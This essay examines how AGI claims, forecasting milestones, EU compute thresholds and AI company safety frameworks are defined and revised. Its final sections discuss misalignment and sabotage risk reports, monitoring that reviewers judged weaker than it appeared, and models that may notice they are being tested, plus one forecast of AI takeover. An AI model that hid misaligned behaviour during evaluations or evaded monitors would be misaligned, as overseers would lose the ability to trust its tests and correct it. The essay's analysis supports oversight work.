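ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Knowledge doesn't count, so a model gets no credit for having memorised every law textbook. Astra matched the median finisher's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, which satisfies the second half of the definition for one kind of game but is almost no evidence that it can acquire "any skill". A casual reader could take 99.9% on a benchmark called ARC-AGI to mean 99.9% of the way to AGI.

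OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" might refer to the number of occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and whether a system qualifies depends heavily on whether physical work is included. Fortune's launch story tightened the definition by replacing "most" with "all", while The Next Web loosened it to systems "generally smarter than humans". Astra clearly fails Fortune's version, but someone could argue that it meets The Next Web's. TechRepublic noted that the launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, which is odd because OpenAI defines AGI by economic work.

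The term "AGI" once had contractual force. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it gained special access to the company's technology that would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to set a low bar for AGI and Microsoft a reason to want a high one. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial threshold the previous year: AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, but it doesn't measure capability. A narrow product with enough customers would meet the threshold, while a system that outperformed every human scientist but ran at a loss would not.

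OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in October 2025. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep rights to models built after it until 2032. The new terms left Microsoft with less to lose from a declaration and gave OpenAI less freedom to make one. At the Astra briefing, Brockman told reporters that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract. His "Welcome to the AGI era" needed nobody's approval and committed OpenAI to nothing, so it is much less informative than a declaration under the 2025 terms would have been.

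Two founders of Google DeepMind define AGI differently. Shane Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do, and reserves "full AGI" for one that can do everything human minds can achieve. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported that he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at about 65%. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that he expected AGI within two to three years. Someone who compared the two dates without the definitions might think the men disagree about the pace of progress, when they may only disagree about what counts as AGI.

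Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein published in 1915. Contamination couldn't explain a success if the cut-off held, because the theory didn't exist yet, but a single modern footnote in a digitised old book could give it away. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what developers now train on, and the model might lack data rather than ability. The human baseline is also very demanding, since Einstein needed years to derive the theory and almost everyone alive would fail the test. That makes it a reasonable test of full AGI but not of Minimal AGI.

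### Do sceptics keep raising the bar?

After the launch, the Australian Computer Society (ACS) quoted an expert named Johnson, who argued that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Johnson said a high score shows strong performance on a benchmark, not that a system belongs to a new category of intelligence. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"*, Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, called the AGI statements a marketing strategy to attract investors. OpenAI certainly has that motive, but that doesn't make the statements false. Johnson's objection is stronger because it applies no matter who makes the claim.

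It also raises the question of what evidence would ever be enough. The best statement of the complaint against sceptics is a thought experiment in Scientific American's article. A friend of the writer suggested taking today's AI back to 1995 and asking people there to judge it. He thought most would call it humanlike, and perhaps superhuman, after seeing it discuss science fluently, translate speech as people talk and draft a passable will. Yet when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, hardly anyone outside the field noticed. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever a machine crosses the boundary of "real intelligence", people redraw it and dismiss what the machine did as merely mechanical.

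Chess provides a good reply. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat every human at chess until programs had general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else. People who had treated chess as a sign of general intelligence had made a mistake, and they were right to stop. The 1995 judges would be making the same kind of inference. In a person, fluent talk about science comes with the ability to learn a job, remember last week and notice a silly mistake, so the judges would assume that the machine had these abilities too. Epoch AI's test on its own work suggests that they would still be partly wrong.

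This reply excuses a sceptic who explains which inference failed, but not one who never commits to a standard. ARC Prize fares fairly well in the comparison. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March it had already written that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so its refusal in September was consistent with its earlier position. It also admitted that it had wrongly predicted AI would still need far more moves than people even after it could solve the games. Once frontier models understood a game, they generally played about as efficiently as humans.

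Chollet has also offered a stopping rule. In his December 2024 post on o3, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This commits him to an endpoint, but a determined test maker can keep finding such tasks for a long time. *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, looked for easy questions that some model had got wrong. A system could outperform people at almost everything and still not count as AGI under Chollet's rule because of a few odd weaknesses with pictures. Human abilities also have gaps, as Scientific American's writer points out, but people rarely notice them because they use themselves as the standard.

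The consultancy Forrester took the opposite position from ARC Prize. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts from AGI to superintelligence. In August 2025, the firm had defined AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills and working with others. Forrester was right to publish its criteria a year before declaring them met. But the definition includes no success rate or human baseline, so "barely competent" software can satisfy it, and a stricter reader could apply it to the same software and reach the opposite verdict.

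Forrester's main example of a critic who changes the standard is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Forrester says he helped to write a definition of AGI, then switched to ten tougher requirements from a bet. If this is his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, Forrester has the order wrong, because the two agreed on the ten tasks in December 2024, about ten months before the definition came out. Some of the tasks, such as making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, are beyond nearly all humans, so Forrester's complaint that the bar is too high is stronger than its complaint that the bar moved.

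### How exaggeration travels from press release to news

Researchers have measured how claims grow between a source and the news, mostly in health science. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal papers behind them and with 668 related news stories. It counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in any of three ways.

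| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A stronger inference from animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' releases. Journalists added some themselves, overstating the research in 10% to 18% of stories when the release hadn't. The team found little evidence for the usual excuse, that exaggerated releases attract more coverage.

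The study was observational, so it couldn't show that wording in a release causes wording in the news. A dramatic finding might lead a press officer and a reporter to exaggerate independently. Several of the same researchers then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). They took 312 health press releases from nine press offices and, for a random selection, proposed wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a caveat about cause and effect, or both. They then analysed the content of 2,257 news stories.

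The effect was small when the researchers compared the groups as randomised. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases where the researchers had proposed better wording and 52% where they hadn't. This was partly because press offices had the final say and often kept their original text, while some releases in the comparison group were accurate anyway. When the researchers compared releases by the wording they actually carried, the figures were 60% with careful wording and 32% without. That gap is much larger, but this comparison wasn't randomised, and offices that accept careful wording may differ in other ways. The most useful result for a press officer is that careful wording didn't reduce coverage, as 55% of releases in both groups got into the news.

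There is less evidence on AI coverage, and it measures something different. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) studied 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study shows how much companies set the agenda, but it didn't check whether the articles overstated what the products could do. It also long predates the systems that companies now announce.

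The Astra launch resembles the British pattern in that OpenAI put the harness in a footnote, and TNW's launch coverage and Fortune's story both left it out until they were corrected. Brockman's hedges about AGI, by contrast, were in the briefing and most of the articles but seldom in the headlines. A handful of stories about one launch can't show how often either omission happens, and the outlets that got it wrong are easier to find because two of them corrected themselves.

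The health studies can't show whether company posts work the same way as the press releases they examined. Sumner and colleagues could call a release exaggerated because they had a peer-reviewed paper to compare it with. Most AI launches have no such paper, and ARC Prize's report on Astra is a rare case in which an outside body published the fuller result on the same day. A company is also selling the thing it describes, which may lead it to exaggerate more than a university does, or lead reporters to discount more of what it says. The trial's finding about coverage may not apply either, because a major model launch will make the news however dull the post is. OpenAI also doesn't depend on the press to reach people. Its account and Altman's both posted links to the announcement on X, and counting news stories can't show how many people read "99.9%" there and never scrolled down to the footnote.

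## How forecasters use milestones

"Welcome to the AGI era" is useless as a forecast because no later event could prove it wrong. Forecasters need resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. Good criteria specify the event, the deadline, the conditions the system must meet and who settles disputes. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probability estimates, and Manifold, where users bet play money, publish these criteria when a question opens. The wording alone can decide the result. A bet that NIF would reach ignition by the end of 2021 would have won under the physicists' definition but lost under the US academies' definition.

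### The odds on an olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary-school students, who have two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, so the score needed for gold changes from year to year. In November 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, chose the contest as a test of their disagreement about how AI would progress. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI winning gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

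Christiano thought the hardest olympiad problems were far beyond machines, and put the chance of an AI solving the hardest one at only 4%. He thought a gold medal was more likely because an AI could win one by luck. In some years four of the six problems are enough for gold, computers can solve many geometry problems and inequalities without insight, and with four contests there were four chances of an easy paper.

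Christiano also worked out in advance how much credit he and Yudkowsky should get. If observers weigh two forecasters by the probability each gave to what happened, a gold medal would multiply Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's by $0.16/0.08=2$. No gold would multiply Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky's by $0.92/0.84\approx1.1$. Christiano, the sceptic, therefore had little to gain and a lot to lose. He later moved this rule to a footnote because neither man had studied the question closely enough to justify such a large shift.

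The two hadn't forecast quite the same event, either. Christiano's probability was for an AI built before the contest winning gold under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky's 16% was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which developers could show on past problems held out of training. Yudkowsky's condition was easier to meet, so the difference in wording may explain some of the twofold gap.

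The matching Manifold market gave a higher probability than either of them. One early bettor reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%, still well above Yudkowsky's figure. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems solved four of the six IMO problems, a silver-medal standard. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written before the 2025 contest, warned that the baseline was already high and that some results would generate hype but little new information. At that point, general-purpose models could solve two of the six problems on the American olympiad.

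### July 2025

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind announced the same for a version of Gemini Deep Think two days later. Each model scored 35 out of 42, with five complete solutions. The contest's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited its own graders. Who did the grading mattered because 35 was that year's gold cutoff, and losing one point would have meant silver. OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could check the marking.

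The same results gave different answers to different questions.

| Question | What it required | Did the July results meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 8% | gold by an AI built before the contest | yes |
| Christiano's 4% | a solution to the hardest problem | no, both systems failed problem 6 |
| Yudkowsky's 16% | the capability existing by the end of 2025 | yes |
| A Metaculus question | gold by an open-source AI | no, both systems were closed |

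The open-source condition was a nuisance to people who cared about capability. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a private bet that copied most of the Metaculus terms but dropped that one, and its author preferred that the winning AI be closed. People also disagreed about whether the main bet was settled. After OpenAI's announcement, one commenter on Christiano's post thought the result didn't yet count under the bet's standards, while another thought it plainly met Yudkowsky's version. The market jumped to 93%. In the discussion under Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one party had already promised to concede on "a credible public announcement" that an AI built before 15 July had answered enough questions. That rule is sensible for a private bet but weak for a claim with money behind it.

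One event can't refute an 8% forecast, since events with that probability should happen about one time in twelve. The way AI won gold counts more against Christiano's forecast. He had expected that a gold, if it came, would come mostly from an easy paper and from methods suited to machines, but two language models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without a specialised solver for geometry or inequalities. His separate judgement about the hardest problem, problem 6, held up for that contest. Anyone who read "AI wins olympiad gold" as "AI can now do olympiad mathematics" would have missed the distinction he had drawn. But a sceptic who relied on problem 6 would have been proved wrong within a year, when AI systems began settling famous open problems.

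### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Metaculus has a question on when the first "weakly general AI" will be publicly known. Its criteria require one system to do all of the following:

1. pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest;
2. score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, short sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to;
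3. reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, in less than 100 hours of play.

The question also requires the system to be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress during the game. Developers can't meet this requirement by combining four specialist programs.

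When a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, Metaculus's pooled forecast for weak AGI was 18 October 2025, but that date passed with the Metaculus question still open. Forecasters disagreed about which condition was the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picks the Turing test, the only condition with an opponent trying to make the system fail. A trader on the Manifold market bet against weak AGI because of the video game condition and the requirement that the system be "unified". GPT-4.5 has since passed as human in short chats, but its judges mostly made small talk, which is an easier test than questioning by someone looking for mistakes.

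A system could meet the criteria without being generally intelligent, or be generally intelligent without meeting them. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous*, a forum post, argues that someone could fine-tune GPT-5 on exam questions, Winograd schemas and the game. That single network would then meet the wording of the criteria without being any more general than before, and might be worse at everything else.

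The opposite failure now looks more likely. Frontier models train on huge collections of web text, which surely contain more than ten SAT papers, and developers don't publish the full list. A strict reader could therefore reject a model for having seen too many school exams, even if it has proved research theorems. The clause was a reasonable defence against contamination when exam scores were in doubt, but today it excludes almost every model of interest from a test of an ability that nobody disputes. Developers also have little to gain from spending 100 hours on an old Atari game, so the recorded date may partly depend on when somebody chooses to run the test.

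Looser wording also causes problems. The Manifold market was to resolve on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and one person refused to bet on the grounds that such experts are biased. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that platforms catch people out through their resolution criteria. He reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Since they can answer any question on demand, a user could ask for odds under several wordings and see how much they change. If two reasonable wordings gave very different odds, that would show that the forecast depends mostly on the wording.

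### Turning a measure into a date

Forecasters usually estimate when a milestone will arrive by choosing a measure, setting the level that counts as the milestone, and extrapolating the trend to that level. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has publicly revised each of these steps in its own forecasts.

The AI Futures Project's first model used METR's time horizons to forecast the arrival of the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The changed inputs included the doubling time and the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, which the project cut from three years to one. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling,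 the lower requirement alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

By August the group had found a measure it liked more. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree sharply about whether the trend should bend upwards. Their preferred replacement was coding uplift $u$, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They extrapolate $u-1$, because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all. If $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait until the required uplift $u^*$ is

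$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}.$$

Suppose uplift $u$ is 1.5 today, must reach 5, and $u-1$ doubles every six months. The wait is three doublings, or 18 months. If today's uplift is really 1.25, the wait is 24 months, and if the doubling time is four months, it is 12. When uplift is barely above 1, a small measurement error can therefore move the date by half a year, and these early speed-ups are the hardest to measure.

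The November update relied on METR's report that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and on its guess that AI caused about 80% of the gain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, close to $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$. (Splitting the gain by simple addition would give 1.8.) Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

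Every forecaster in the group now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group used several methods to estimate the date. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

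| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

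These estimates agree to within about 18 months, but they aren't independent, because most rest on data from or about one company. The predicted date depends most on the speed-up itself. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. When the group also required its model to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because a high reading without an earlier one allows the model to fit very fast growth. The group cautions that its modelling may contain errors and that it couldn't determine why the August model was wrong.

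Several other forecasters changed their dates in the same weeks. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano, who took the cautious side of the olympiad bet, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. These dates refer to different events, so they can't be averaged. Many of the revisions also respond to the same METR report, so treating each one as separate evidence counts that report several times.

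### Too slow or too fast?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including those he made on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
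| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

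Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders expected progress somewhat too soon, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months. Epoch AI's correction of faulty FrontierMath problems in June 2026 probably explains some of the score's rise to 94%. It can't explain why Todd's forecast for 2026 was too low, because the score passed that forecast a year early on the uncorrected test.

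The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and a version in Lean later confirmed the theorem. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He reasoned partly that a model might do well on hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and still lack new ideas. That was a fair objection to a benchmark milestone, but it made his forecast less accurate.

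Some forecasts erred the other way and expected progress too soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. But the speed-up METR reported in November put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario, so whether *AI 2027* was too fast depends on the measure. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a reasonable case for eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and METR didn't estimate one above eight hours until February 2026.

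Attention-grabbing public predictions have fared much worse. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which only the one about olympiad gold came true. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its 20% hit rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters. Another miss, the prediction that AI would write 90% of code, came true late, in 2026, for one company's code, Anthropic's.

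Todd's record also has limits. He chose the period and the questions, and most of his misses came from one surprise, the faster trend that began in 2024. He had forecast a rate between that trend and the older, slower one. He also gave too little weight to gains at low scores, such as a rise from 2% to 4%, which on an exponential curve is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Inflated milestones have mostly distorted predictions about jobs and products. On benchmarks and research, forecasters have erred more by discounting real results, by almost three decades in the mathematics survey. They did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

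## Government thresholds, company safety rules and reporting standards

Forecasters can replace a poor measure within months, as the AI Futures Project did with time horizons. But governments and AI companies attach duties to their measures, so a poor measure can exempt a dangerous model or burden a harmless one until somebody rewrites the rule.

### The European Union's line at $10^{25}$ operations

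The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models. There is no agreed way to measure these capabilities, so legislators added a proxy that developers can calculate. According to the law firm Freshfields, regulators presume a model qualifies if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

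Developers know their training compute much earlier than they know a test score. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or expecting to meet it. The notice has to include the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to make the estimate, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture.

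A common rule of thumb for the second kind is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3, the model with the $5.6 million training bill, uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6\times(3.7\times10^{10})\times(1.48\times10^{13})\approx3.3\times10^{24}.$$

That is about a third of the EU's line. DeepSeek-V3 would not have triggered the presumption unless its other training had tripled the total.

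Under the Act's recitals, all computing meant to improve a model before release counts toward the threshold, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Computing that a released model uses to answer questions doesn't count, so the o3 preview would have been on the same side of the EU's threshold at either of its ARC-AGI-1 scores. Leaving out run-time computing has a practical justification, because customers decide how much to use and no developer could report the figure in advance. But the threshold becomes a weaker indicator of what a model can do as developers rely more on long reasoning.

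A developer's further work on its own model counts as part of the same model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For example, if the original took $3\times10^{25}$ operations, a second company could add 30%, or $9\times10^{24}$, without becoming a provider, even though that is nearly three times the estimate for all of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. If the second company couldn't know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines would set the limit at a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3\times10^{24}$, and the same work would make it a provider. This fallback is stricter because it assumes the original used only $10^{25}$ operations, the minimum for a model above the threshold.

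A lower threshold helps decide which models count as general-purpose. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the Commission's working paper, which proposed $10^{22}$ operations, with the final guidelines of July 2025, which used $10^{23}$. According to PPC Land, the Commission's experts had examined eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between $7.5\times10^{22}$ and $6.5\times10^{23}$ operations to train. The tenfold increase removed many small models from the law's reach, and it happened during a public consultation, before the duties began.

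The July 2025 guidelines left the systemic-risk threshold at $10^{25}$. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start fining developers a year later. The Commission can also move the threshold or add other indicators as technology changes. If the threshold stays fixed, cheaper chips push unremarkable models over it, while better training methods let capable ones stay below.

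### Company thresholds for automating AI research

The largest American developers publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. All three frameworks in the table cover the automation of AI research, because a model that helps build its successors faster could make every other danger arrive sooner. The table's wording comes from the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

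| Company | Replacement | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | AI improves at twice the pace expected without AI's help, and twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | a superhuman research-scientist agent | a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
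| Google DeepMind | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |

Meeting either condition crosses a company's threshold. If METR's estimate of a doubled pace is right, Anthropic would be about at its own threshold for acceleration and far below OpenAI's.

Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. "Twice the pace" means making two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain ($9\times9=81$).

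Companies benefit from announcing at a product launch that a model has reached a milestone, but they usually have an incentive to find that it remains below a safety threshold. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its research threshold, it must submit its risk report to an outside reviewer when the public version is heavily redacted. It has also promised that, if it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, though since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to demand an outside review regardless.

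Google also decides for itself whether its models have reached its thresholds. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both research thresholds as not reached, and it puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30%. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Some of the gap may arise because FutureSearch's estimate counts only crossings that a company reports.

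OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is a counterexample. OpenAI rates a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. It then declared in the system card, the safety document published with a model, that Astra was its first model to do so (OpenAI (2026)), and released it widely. The admission brought scrutiny that the company could have tried to avoid, but it also advertised Astra's strength to customers, so OpenAI had some incentive to make it.

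### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's thresholds are the easiest to trace because the company publishes a changelog with reasons for each revision. Its 2023 policy included a threshold for models that could act autonomously, tested with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought such abilities needed its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in March 2025 into two thresholds, one for automating an entry-level researcher's work and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress.

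On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic completely rewrote the policy, dropping that threshold and keeping the one for acceleration.

Crossing the entry-level threshold used to require Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risk of misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic's new risk reports cover that subject every three to six months whether or not a model has crossed anything, so the public still gets the analysis but no longer gets a signal that a model has reached the threshold. More importantly, the rewrite dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell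 short, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

In a smaller revision in April, Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI's capabilities, not researchers' productivity. By June the median respondent to its staff survey was reporting a fourfold gain in output. If the threshold had referred to researchers' productivity, those estimates would have put Anthropic past it.

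The July revision concerned a case in which AI speeds up research while other things slow it down. Suppose that chips, staff and human ideas alone would now produce only 60% of the old pace, and that AI doubles this to 120%. The threshold isn't crossed, because progress would have to reach twice the old pace. Anthropic set it this way because it wants to detect the start of a runaway loop, and a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect one. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

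This version took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the next risk report. Each of the three 2026 revisions either removed a lower threshold or excluded a reading under which a model would have crossed sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the report, expects companies to keep modifying thresholds that their models cross, in ways that look harmless one at a time (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the rewrite of the policy as necessary flexibility in an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The argument for the July revision is sound, since a doubling relative to an imaginary world without AI would be very hard to measure. But readers can't tell whether the company keeps revising the threshold because it is learning what it meant or because it is avoiding a finding that a model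 has crossed it, and the timing makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

In May 2025, eight days before it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic removed corrupt or compromised insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand. It said the main danger was large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that a few employees stealing the model would have little effect on that danger.

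### METR's reviews of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best tests.

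On 20 October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

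The evidence therefore supported a conclusion about July's models but very little about their successors. An assurance based on models' limited ability gets weaker with every release. Behavioural tests can't easily replace that assurance, because models may notice they are being tested. METR (2026) had raised this problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

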